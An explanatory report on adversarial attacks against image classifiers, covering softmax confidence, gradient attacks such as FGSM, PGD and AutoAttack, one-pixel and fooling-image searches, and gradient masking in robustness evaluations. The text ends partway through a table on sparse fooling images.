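# Do image classifiers' failures on altered and artificial images show weak models or flawed tests?

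## How a classifier picks a label, and what counts as a failure

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list of classes, its label set. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from pictures that people have labelled. The most important collection for this report is ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, ranging from familiar ones like "lion" to narrow ones like "Chesapeake Bay retriever". Networks trained on ImageNet label ordinary photographs well, but they fail on some pictures that a person would find easy, and researchers can produce such pictures at will.

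In a well-known case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by a calculated amount too small to see, and GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". A radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*, reports the network's confidence as 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it. Goodfellow explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture used for publication, so the two published pandas are identical.

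The other case starts with an all-black canvas. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) searched pixel by pixel for changes that raised the score of a class chosen in advance. To a person, the resulting images look like scattered dots on black. With ViT-B/16, a transformer network, the median score for the chosen class across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 99.61%, with 3.62% of the pixels changed. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, reached 98.02% with 1.25% changed.

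Some researchers take both cases as proof that the networks have learned the wrong things. Others reply that part of the failure comes from the test itself, because the network must pick a label from a fixed list even for a picture of nothing. To judge between these views, we need to know where a figure like 99.61% comes from.

### From pixels to a percentage

A digital picture reaches the network as a long row of numbers, one brightness value per pixel and colour. The network's last layer turns these into one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula then converts the logits into percentages. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the value for class i is

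$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The results are positive and sum to one, so people treat them as probabilities. The classifier's label is the class with the highest value, and that value is its confidence. However, predictions made with 99% confidence are not necessarily right 99% of the time.

Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Now add 100 to each logit, or subtract 10 from each. The percentages stay exactly the same, because adding a constant c multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor:

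$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i$$

*Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) uses this proof to show that larger logits need not mean higher confidence. A lemma in *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how AI agents choose tools, proves the converse, that two sets of logits give the same softmax output only if they differ by a constant. Softmax therefore keeps every difference between the classes' logits and discards only their overall level.

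This matters for the dotted canvas. Suppose a logit of 102 meant a great deal of evidence for a class and a logit of −8 meant hardly any. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would then mean that a picture fits all three classes well, and logits of −8, −9 and −10 would mean that it fits none of them. Softmax returns 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% in both cases. These percentages can show a tie between classes, but not that the evidence for every class is weak.

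The usual training loss depends only on the softmax output, so it doesn't fix the overall level that softmax discards, and only experiments can show whether that level carries useful information in a real network. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) give an example where it does in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and compared one CIFAR-10 picture with one from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The softmax confidences were almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.99. Their alternative score, the logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator, changes with the overall level, and it was 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 picture and 7.11 for the house number. For that pair, at least, the network's raw output separated the two pictures and softmax removed most of the separation.

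Softmax also hides differences between very confident predictions. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) points out that, at limited decimal precision, the output stops changing even as the largest logit keeps growing. With 1,000 classes, the top label's probability rounds to 100.00% whether its logit leads all the others by 20 or by 30.

### A forced label is not a forced confidence

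A classifier with no way to decline must return some label for every input, whether a photograph or a blank canvas, because some logit is always the highest or tied for it. This forced choice does not make the winning percentage high, although complaints about fixed lists often treat being forced to pick a label and being confident in it as one problem.

If all 1,000 ImageNet logits are equal, each class gets 0.1%. The classifier still returns a label, by whatever rule breaks the tie, but with a confidence that would mislead nobody. To reach 99%, one logit has to pull away from the rest. If the other 999 are equal and the leader stands d above them, then

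$$\frac{e^d}{e^d + 999} = 0.99 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \ln(99 \times 999) \approx 11.5$$

Since logits enter through an exponential, a lead of 11.5 means that the leader's term in the sum is nearly 100,000 times as large as each rival's. The same calculation gives the lead required at other confidences and for a shorter list:

| Confidence in the top class | Lead needed with 10 classes | Lead needed with 1,000 classes |
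|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 6.8 | 11.5 |
| 99.99% | 11.4 | 16.1 |

Real logits are not so even. If one rival is close and the other 998 are far behind, a lead of 4.6 over that rival is enough for 99%. A smaller lead never is, and 11.5 always is. A longer list therefore tends to make high confidence harder to reach, especially where it contains many similar classes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran into this when they evolved artificial pictures to score highly in each ImageNet class. Their search did worst on dogs and cats. One explanation they offer is that a picture has to score high for one breed and low for all its relatives before softmax will report a high value. (The other is that the network had seen more dogs and cats and was simply harder to fool there.)

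So the list alone does not explain a confident label on a meaningless picture. Nguyen and colleagues remark that their pictures could have received low confidence across all classes but did not. Goodfellow and colleagues say they would have preferred a nearly uniform output from a classifier whose list contains only real objects.

A network can fall far short of that ideal even on a plain black image, which nobody had to search for. Codewords' *Neural networks are magical* describes feeding one to GoogLeNet, which labelled it "velvet" at 27%, with "paper towel" at 4%. An invisible change to the image then raised "paper towel" to 16%. The 27% is well below the 99% that Gupta and colleagues got from their dotted canvases on other networks, but it is still 270 times an equal share among the labels. The list of labels explains why the network gave the image a label at all, but not why its confidence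 was so far above an equal share.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels. They generated 10,000 images of random noise, gave them to several classifiers with the same ten labels, and counted an error whenever any digit scored above 50%. A network with a softmax output layer made errors on 98.35% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. They then replaced softmax with ten separate sigmoids, which score each class independently, so all ten scores can be near zero at once. The error rate fell to 68%. An RBF network, whose units respond only to images near particular points in image space, made no errors.

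That is decent evidence that the scoring rule contributes to the failure but doesn't fully explain it, since even when the network could reject every digit, it accepted one for about two in three noise images. The RBF result shows that low confidence on noise is possible with the same ten labels, though such networks generalise poorly to new pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to make no errors on this noise without losing accuracy on clean digits, but a single calculated step away from the noise fooled it again.

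Softmax confidence is more reliable than its reputation suggests on unfamiliar pictures that nobody has optimised to fool the classifier. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, agree that a softmax layer alone handles pictures that fall between two classes but doesn't protect against pictures unlike the training data. In trained networks, however, the earlier layers tend to respond weakly to unfamiliar content, which brings the logits closer together. Across datasets and architectures, the paper reports that softmax confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. These results exclude attacked pictures. High confidence on unfamiliar pictures is therefore common but not inevitable, and the extreme figures in this field mostly come from deliberate searches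 for pictures that produce them.

### What an attack may change, and what counts as a mistake

The altered panda is a perturbed image, which is a real picture changed, usually slightly, so that the classifier gives it a different label. The dotted canvas is a fooling image, Nguyen and colleagues' term for an artificial picture that people do not recognise but a classifier labels with high confidence. It is also an out-of-distribution input, meaning an input unlike the data the classifier was trained on. That category is much wider, and most inputs in it, such as the house number given to a CIFAR-10 network, were not made to fool a classifier.

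A classifier's answer on a perturbed image is usually judged against the label people gave the original. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that this standard assumes the change is too small to alter what the picture really shows. They add that it is philosophically difficult to say what the real class is when a picture does not show a real object. This difficulty applies to fooling images, which have no original and no correct label on the list. A classifier that must choose a label will be wrong whichever one it picks, so only its confidence can count as a failure.

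To keep the assumption plausible for perturbed images, researchers set a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε): the largest change an attack may make, by a stated distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the distances in common use. With x for the original, x′ for the altered picture, and brightness running from 0 to 1:

- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|. Every pixel may change, but none by more than ε.
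- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². It can stay small when many values change very slightly.
- The pixel count, or L0, is the number of pixels that differ, however large each change is.

The same change can be small by one of these measures and large by another. A typical ImageNet input has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an L-infinity distance of only 0.016, but an L2 distance of about 6.1 and a pixel count of 50,176, which is the entire picture. Turning one black pixel white gives an L-infinity distance of 1, the largest possible, but an L2 distance of 1.7 and a pixel count of 1. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. Gupta and colleagues set no budget, and a budget would make little sense for a fooling image, because there is no original picture whose meaning it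 could protect.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier picks one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The panda attack was untargeted. It altered the picture to make the correct label less likely, and the classifier happened to pick "gibbon". The canvas attack was targeted and was run once for each of the 1,000 classes. An untargeted success can prove less, because when the list of labels includes many dog breeds, mistaking one kind of retriever for another is enough.

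The standard summary figure is robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers built to resist attack, defines it as the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can check every change for a large network, so in practice the reported figure is the share still correct after the strongest attack tried. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find more errors. RobustBench uses L-infinity budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, following thresholds meant to leave the true label unchanged.

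Under these rules, the problem has shrunk but remains. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) labels 93.6% of pictures correctly when they are unaltered and 75.28% under attack. On ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.7% and 62.3% for the strongest of the four robust models it studies. These scores depend only on the labels, so a confident error counts the same as a hesitant one, and the definition doesn't cover a classifier that declines to answer.

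### The question

Which part of a reported failure would remain if the labels, the scoring or the option to decline were changed?

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so "gibbon" already had the highest logit for the panda image before softmax was applied. Any other formula that preserves the order would also return "gibbon" and could only lower the 99.3% confidence. The choice of formula might matter a good deal for the canvas, where the failure is the confidence itself.

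The correct label for the panda image was on the list, but the network chose another, whereas no label on the list was correct for the canvas. Reznik and colleagues make the related point that classifiers learn to tell object classes from one another, not necessarily objects from arbitrary non-objects, so fooling images test their class boundaries less directly.

Abstaining, or declining to give a label, would be the right response to a canvas of dots. For the panda, it would be better than answering "gibbon" but would still fall short. Goodfellow argues that people label such pictures correctly, so a correct label is possible and should be the goal. He also argues that a spammer, for example, would still benefit from producing messages that a filter declines to classify.

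## Methods that alter a photograph until the label changes

To attack a photograph, an attacker searches within the perturbation budget for a picture that the classifier labels wrongly, though there may be none. Trying every candidate is impossible, because even if each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet input could only rise or fall by exactly ε, there would be 2 to the power of 150,528 pictures to try. Attacks differ in how they search and in how much information about the network they use. A white-box attack uses the network's internal weights, while a black-box attack only feeds in pictures and reads the output.

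### One step along the gradient

The quickest white-box search uses a calculation from training. A loss function measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label y. The usual one, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where p_y is the network's confidence in the correct class. It is near zero when that confidence is near 100% and grows as the confidence falls. Training calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The same calculation can be done for each pixel value in the picture. The resulting list of numbers, one per pixel value, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, written ∇ₓL. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the picture so that the loss rises.

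The panda attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, known as the fast gradient sign method, does this in a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative. Each pixel value then moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which is the largest change the L-infinity limit allows. For the panda, ε was only 0.007.

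For example, a linear classifier could label an image of four grey pixels by multiplying each pixel's value by a weight and adding up the results. A positive sum means "cat" and a negative sum means "dog".

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | |
| Original picture | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| After the attack, ε = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.15 |

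The original is a cat with 59% confidence. To hurt "cat", the attack lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each pixel contributes ε times the size of its weight, so the score falls by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and the label becomes "dog" at 54%. There are 16 ways to move each of the four pixels up or down by 0.1, and only two of them change the label, so an attacker who chose at random would usually fail. (The total fall grows with the number of pixels, which is why much smaller changes are enough in a real photograph.)

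For a linear classifier, no other change within the limit ε does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, and the method raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That is a large limit, but they point out that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The method also worked on nonlinear networks. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional network mislabeled 87.15% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

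Testing random changes shows whether a network fails on any small disturbance, which would be a different problem from failing only on chosen ones. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) made this comparison on ImageNet. A gradient-based attack fooled ResNet50 on 93.3% of images without changing any value by as much as 0.1. The paper then tested 2,000 random changes per image, drawn from a range ten times as large, measured by straight-line distance. At most 2.5% of images were misclassified under any of them. An attack that searches for these failures therefore finds them for most images, though random changes very rarely cause them.

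### Many small steps

A network's gradient describes its behavior only close to the original picture, and a full step of size ε may go well beyond that. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in the direction the sign method picks than in random directions. The one-step results on ImageNet also suggest that the search is crude. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives error rates of only 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32, so making the budget sixteen times as large made little difference.

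Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With α for the size of a step, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

The symbol Π stands for the projection, which brings the picture back within the budget. Under an L-infinity limit, the projection takes any value that has moved more than ε from the original and sets it back to the limit. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, a pixel that began at 120 stays between 112 and 128 throughout the search. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can repeat it from several starting points and keep the best result.

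Mądry and colleagues compared one-step and multi-step attacks on a network they had hardened by adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images with their original labels. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. With a budget of 8 levels, the one-step attack reduced this to 56.1%, seven small steps to 50.0%, and twenty to 45.8%. The network, pictures and budget were the same throughout, so the drop of about ten points between one step and twenty came from failures that the weaker attack had missed.

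To test whether a better search could find many more altered pictures that fool the network, Mądry and colleagues ran their attack on a few pictures, from 100,000 random starting points for each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find pictures with much higher loss, and this has held up fairly well for their own network.

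An attacker who can't see the weights can estimate the gradient from the network's outputs. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, describe a popular method that adds many random patterns to the picture, then averages the patterns, weighting each by how well it served the attack. With enough samples, this average points along the gradient. Their own method, which moves a group of candidate pictures towards the best ones, did better on untargeted ImageNet attacks but worse on targeted ones, which they consider harder.

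### AutoAttack

Projected gradient descent can also fail badly, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of its failures to two choices. One is the step size, which the attacker normally fixes in advance. The other is the cross-entropy loss. With z_i for the logit of class i, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

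If the network assigns the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, every p_i in this sum is close to 0. At limited decimal precision, they all round to exactly zero, which makes the gradient zero too. The attack then has no direction to follow, so it leaves the picture unchanged.

A network can resist gradient attacks that use cross-entropy because its logits are large, which has little to do with how robust it is. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 changes none of its labels but pushes the softmax output to 100%. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. It labelled 81.30% of unaltered pictures correctly and still scored 79.67% under an improved gradient attack that used cross-entropy, so it looked almost immune. Dividing the logits by a constant made an ordinary gradient attack far more effective, and a wider set of attacks brought the score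 down to 40.22%.

They proposed a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, so the loss turns positive exactly when the label changes. Adding a constant to all logits or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the ratio unchanged, so large logits alone no longer make the attack fail.

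AutoAttack is their standard battery of four attacks, none of which needs tuning for a particular network:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy is projected gradient descent that halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best picture so far.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the new loss aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
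- Square Attack uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 random changes, keeping those that help.

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Using all four matters because each attack can miss errors that another finds. On one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB found no errors, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Across the networks that Croce and Hein tested, Auto-PGD trailed the best single attack by as much as 89 percentage points with the cross-entropy loss and by at most 12 with the new loss.

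They ran the battery on 49 networks from recent papers on defences. In 48 cases, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8. One handwritten-digit defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The best current models do far better, but the RobustBench ranking still relies on the battery.

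### Changing a single pixel

Gradient attacks usually change every pixel a little. A second family of attacks changes very few pixels, but by any amount. In the four-pixel example above, raising only pixel 2 from 0.4 to 1 takes the score from 0.35 to −0.85, a stronger "dog" result than the sign method produced, although that one pixel is a quarter of the picture.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, tried the simplest version on real networks. In images that the network had labelled correctly, they picked a pixel at random, set each of its three colour values to size p with the original sign, and checked whether the label changed. On CIFAR-10 with p = 100, the label changed for almost 80% of the randomly chosen pixels.

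That figure is less alarming because some of the altered inputs are not pictures that an image file could hold. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan concede that large values of p produce pixels outside the valid range. With p = 1 the attack still changed the labels of some images, from car to truck and from cat to dog, but fewer pixels had this effect. They also found fewer such pixels in the 96 by 96 images of the STL10 dataset, and suggested that a single pixel matters less at higher resolution. On ImageNet they changed 50 pixels at once and allowed up to 5,000 tries per image. Fifty pixels out of 50,176 is about 0.1% of the picture, about the same share as one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

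Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, kept to valid colours and replaced the random choice with a search by differential evolution, a method loosely modelled on natural selection. Each candidate is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each generation it combines existing candidates to produce 400 children, and a child replaces its parent if it does better, for instance by producing a higher confidence in the target class. The search stops after at most 100 generations. It requires only the confidences that the network returns, not gradients.

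Their success rates for changing the label to any wrong class depend heavily on the pictures:

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy before the attack | Evolved pixel | Random pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle version of CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | AllConv | 86.94% | 68.71% | 49.70% |
| | Network in Network | 87.70% | 72.85% | 41.72% |
| | VGG16 | 85.45% | 63.53% | 15.57% |
| Original CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | AllConv | | 22.60% | |
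| | Network in Network | | 35.20% | |
| | VGG16 | | 31.40% | |
| ImageNet, 227 × 227 | AlexNet | 57.26% | 16.04% | |

The Kaggle test set, from a public machine-learning competition, contains pictures that had already been blurred, rotated, clipped or sprinkled with bad pixels. Su and colleagues also included pictures that the networks had mislabelled before any attack. On the original test set they used only correctly labelled pictures, and the success rates fell by half or more. Mislabelled pictures can't account for the whole drop, since they made up only 12–15% of the Kaggle set. Su and colleagues attributed the drop to cleaner pictures, on which the networks are more accurate and more confident. A follow-up, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), also excluded pictures that were misclassified before the attack.

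The random-pixel control weakens the headline further, at least for two of the networks. On the Kaggle pictures, a random pixel of random colour did more than half as well as the evolved one on AllConv and Network in Network, so many of those pictures must have been close to a change of label already. VGG16 was different, as the search found four times as many failures as chance did. (How fair the control was is hard to judge. Su and colleagues describe the random search as 100 tries per image, but also as using the same 80,000 evaluations as the evolutionary one.)

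Tiny pictures and weak networks may have made the one-pixel result look stronger than it was. One pixel is about 0.1% of a 32 by 32 picture but about 0.002% of a 224 by 224 picture. The ImageNet row is the best available test of this objection and mostly supports it. The success rate was 16.04%, on a network that got more than two in five pictures wrong without any attack. The average confidence in the wrong label was 22.91%, compared with 65–79% on the Kaggle pictures. Some of these changes may also have been to similar classes, since the attack only lowered the confidence in the original class and accepted any replacement.

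Still, changing one pixel in 50,000 was enough to change the label of 16% of the ImageNet photographs. Su and colleagues gave the ImageNet search no more evaluations than the CIFAR-10 search, although it had about fifty times as many positions to cover, so a longer search would probably have succeeded on more photographs. With a sample of only 150 images, sampling error alone allows a true rate from about 11% to 23%. ImageNet also differs from CIFAR-10 in both number of classes and picture size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution.

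Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's second attack gives some evidence about the network's strength. Each round searches near the pixels that did the most damage in the previous one, and the attack keeps colours within the valid range. Changing about 0.4% of the pixels raised one ImageNet network's error rate from 58.27% to 93.59%, so it now got wrong about 85% of the pictures it had got right. A more accurate network, though also weak by current standards, went from 46.40% to 72.07% with 0.55% of the pixels changed, and got wrong about 48% of the pictures it had got right.

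This distinction between small and large pictures is often overlooked. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists a single success rate for differential evolution, 42–71%, for "CIFAR-10, ImageNet" together, although Su and colleagues' ImageNet result is far below 42%. The gradient attacks are much stronger evidence about whether classifiers have learned the wrong things, because they succeed on most photographs at full ImageNet size with changes that people can hardly see. A single altered pixel is often visible, because the one-pixel attack typically changed its colour values by about half the available range.

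### Tests that hide failures

These tests can conceal failures as well as exaggerate them, although critics usually worry about exaggeration. In gradient masking, a defence makes the gradient useless to an attack that follows it, so the attack fails even though the network is no more robust.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, under the budgets that the defences' designers had chosen.

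Thermometer encoding is one example of this. It replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A change from 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the row as it is, so the gradient is zero, but a change to 0.71 adds another 1 and may affect the label. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, which restored a usable direction for changing the image. Other defences altered the picture at random before classifying it, so the gradient changed from run to run. Athalye and colleagues got around these by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

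| Defence | Robust accuracy its designers reported | After Athalye and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the picture first | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the resizing defence had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Adversarial training alone gave about 50% at the budget used in the second row, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust while raising its reported score by 30 points. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claimed robustness.

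They also listed warning signs: a one-step attack beats one with many steps, a black-box attack beats a white-box attack despite having less information, random search succeeds where gradients fail, a larger budget doesn't produce more failures, or an attack with no limit doesn't always succeed. An earlier result of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan looks suspicious by these standards. On one VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the sign method produced no failures, while their black-box search raised the error rate from 11.62% to 97.51%. Most likely, the gradient attack was not working. The signs are only a guide, however. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that some defences mask gradients without showing these signs.

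Gradient masking is still a problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct a picture before classification. One defence kept 78.84% accuracy under a standard white-box attack but 0.98% under an attack adapted to it. A black-box attack had already reduced its accuracy to 48.76%, and a black-box attack doing more damage than a white-box one is a warning sign of masking. Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) trained networks to read marks on ballots and found that some returned a confidence of exactly 1. Rounding had reduced the gradient to zero, which made the networks look more robust than they were. A modified version of Croce and Hein's loss fixed this. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, finds that no single procedure yet handles every kind of system.

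A successful attack is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one. Anyone can feed the altered picture to the network, measure the change and confirm the error, whereas a failed attack may mean either that the network is robust or that the search was poor.

Sometimes the search is poor because of the software. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks and found five programming errors in published attack code. They gave each implementation the same maximum number of calls to the network, and for every picture they recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found. They then scored each implementation by how close it came to this record across a range of limits on the size of the change, with 100% for matching it on every picture and 0% for finding nothing. The record is only the best result from these attacks,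 so even a perfect score doesn't prove that no smaller change exists.

The same attack can get very different scores depending on how it is implemented. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report that Auto-PGD, the method at the core of AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A developer who used only the second library could mistakenly report a network as robust when the first would have shown otherwise.

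## Methods that build a confident label from scattered pixels

A search for a fooling image starts from noise, a simple pattern or a blank canvas, and keeps changes that raise the network's confidence in a chosen class. Most of these searches are black-box attacks.

How bad a confident label is depends on what the picture contains. A network that labels red stitching on a white background "baseball" is giving too much weight to a real feature of baseballs. The same label on a few hundred unrelated dots would be a stranger failure. Over the past decade, researchers have removed more and more of the recognisable content from images to test whether networks still label them confidently.

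### Evolved static and evolved patterns

Nguyen and colleagues evolved their pictures against AlexNet, the weak ImageNet network from the one-pixel tests. Their search kept an archive of the best picture found so far for each of the 1,000 classes. At each step, it mutated a copy of a random picture from the archive and ran the result through the network. The new picture replaced the stored picture for any class where it scored higher.

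Each picture used one of two encodings. The direct encoding stores three numbers for each pixel in a 256 by 256 image. These 196,608 numbers start as random noise and mutate independently, and the resulting pictures look like television static. The other encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Passing the horizontal position through a bell curve makes the picture symmetrical, and passing the vertical position through a sine wave makes it repeat from top to bottom. One mutation can therefore change the whole picture in a regular way.

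On handwritten digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, but the static reached only 21.59% after 20,000. The static reached 99% or more for 45 of the 1,000 classes, however.

It would be natural to conclude that a network trained on over a million photographs is hard to fool with static. That conclusion was mostly wrong, as Gupta and colleagues found when they repeated both searches and then gave them more queries, a query being one picture run through the network. Their median confidences were:

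| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, original length | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Patterns, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Static, original length | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Static, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |

With about six times as many queries, static rose from 25.89% to 99.91% on AlexNet and overtook the patterns. The first figure was low mainly because the search was too short, just as a weak attack on a photograph can make a network look robust.

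People would not name the objects in these patterns unprompted, but someone who knows the label can often see where it came from. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and their "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The search only has to produce features that distinguish one class from the others, not a whole object. Many of the pictures repeat such a feature, and when the researchers removed some of the copies by hand, the classifier's confidence often fell a little.

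Other networks gave some of the pictures the same labels, which also suggests that the patterns contain real class features. A second network with the same design, trained from a different random start, gave 64.4% of the pictures the same top label. AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave the same top label to about 20%, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Extreme confidence transferred much less often than the labels did, with only 6.1% of the pictures scoring 99% or more on both networks of the same design.

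### A few pixels on a plain canvas

In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) wanted pictures with no class features. They defined a sparse fooling image as a single-colour canvas with a small number k of altered pixels.

For a simple classifier, they could prove when such an image exists. Take a linear classifier with two classes, and let δᵢ be the weight of pixel i for the target class minus its weight for the other class. On a black canvas every pixel is zero and contributes nothing. The best choice is to set the k pixels with the largest positive δᵢ to full brightness R, and the target's confidence can then reach M exactly when

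$$\ln\left(\frac{M}{1-M}\right) \le R \sum_{i \in I(k)} \delta_i$$

where I(k) is the set of chosen pixels. The right side is the target's lead in logits. A confidence of 90% needs a lead of 2.2, so with R = 1, five pixels with δᵢ of 0.44 each are enough. Ten such pixels give a lead of 4.4 and a confidence of almost 99%. The lead grows steadily with each pixel, and nothing on the blank canvas counts against the target.

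Kumano and colleagues tested deep networks by experiment. They reused the differential evolution search from the one-pixel attack, with 500 candidates and 3,000 rounds, but started from a plain canvas instead of a photograph. These are average confidences for some of the CIFAR-10 classes on a black canvas:

| Target class | VGG16, no dots | VGG16, 1 pixel | VGG16, 5 pixels | ResNet50, 5 pixels | ResNet50, 125 pixels |
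|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0% | 87% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Car | 0% | 7% | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Cat | 62% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Dog | 0% | 37% | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Truck | 0% | 94% | 99% | 8% | 99% |

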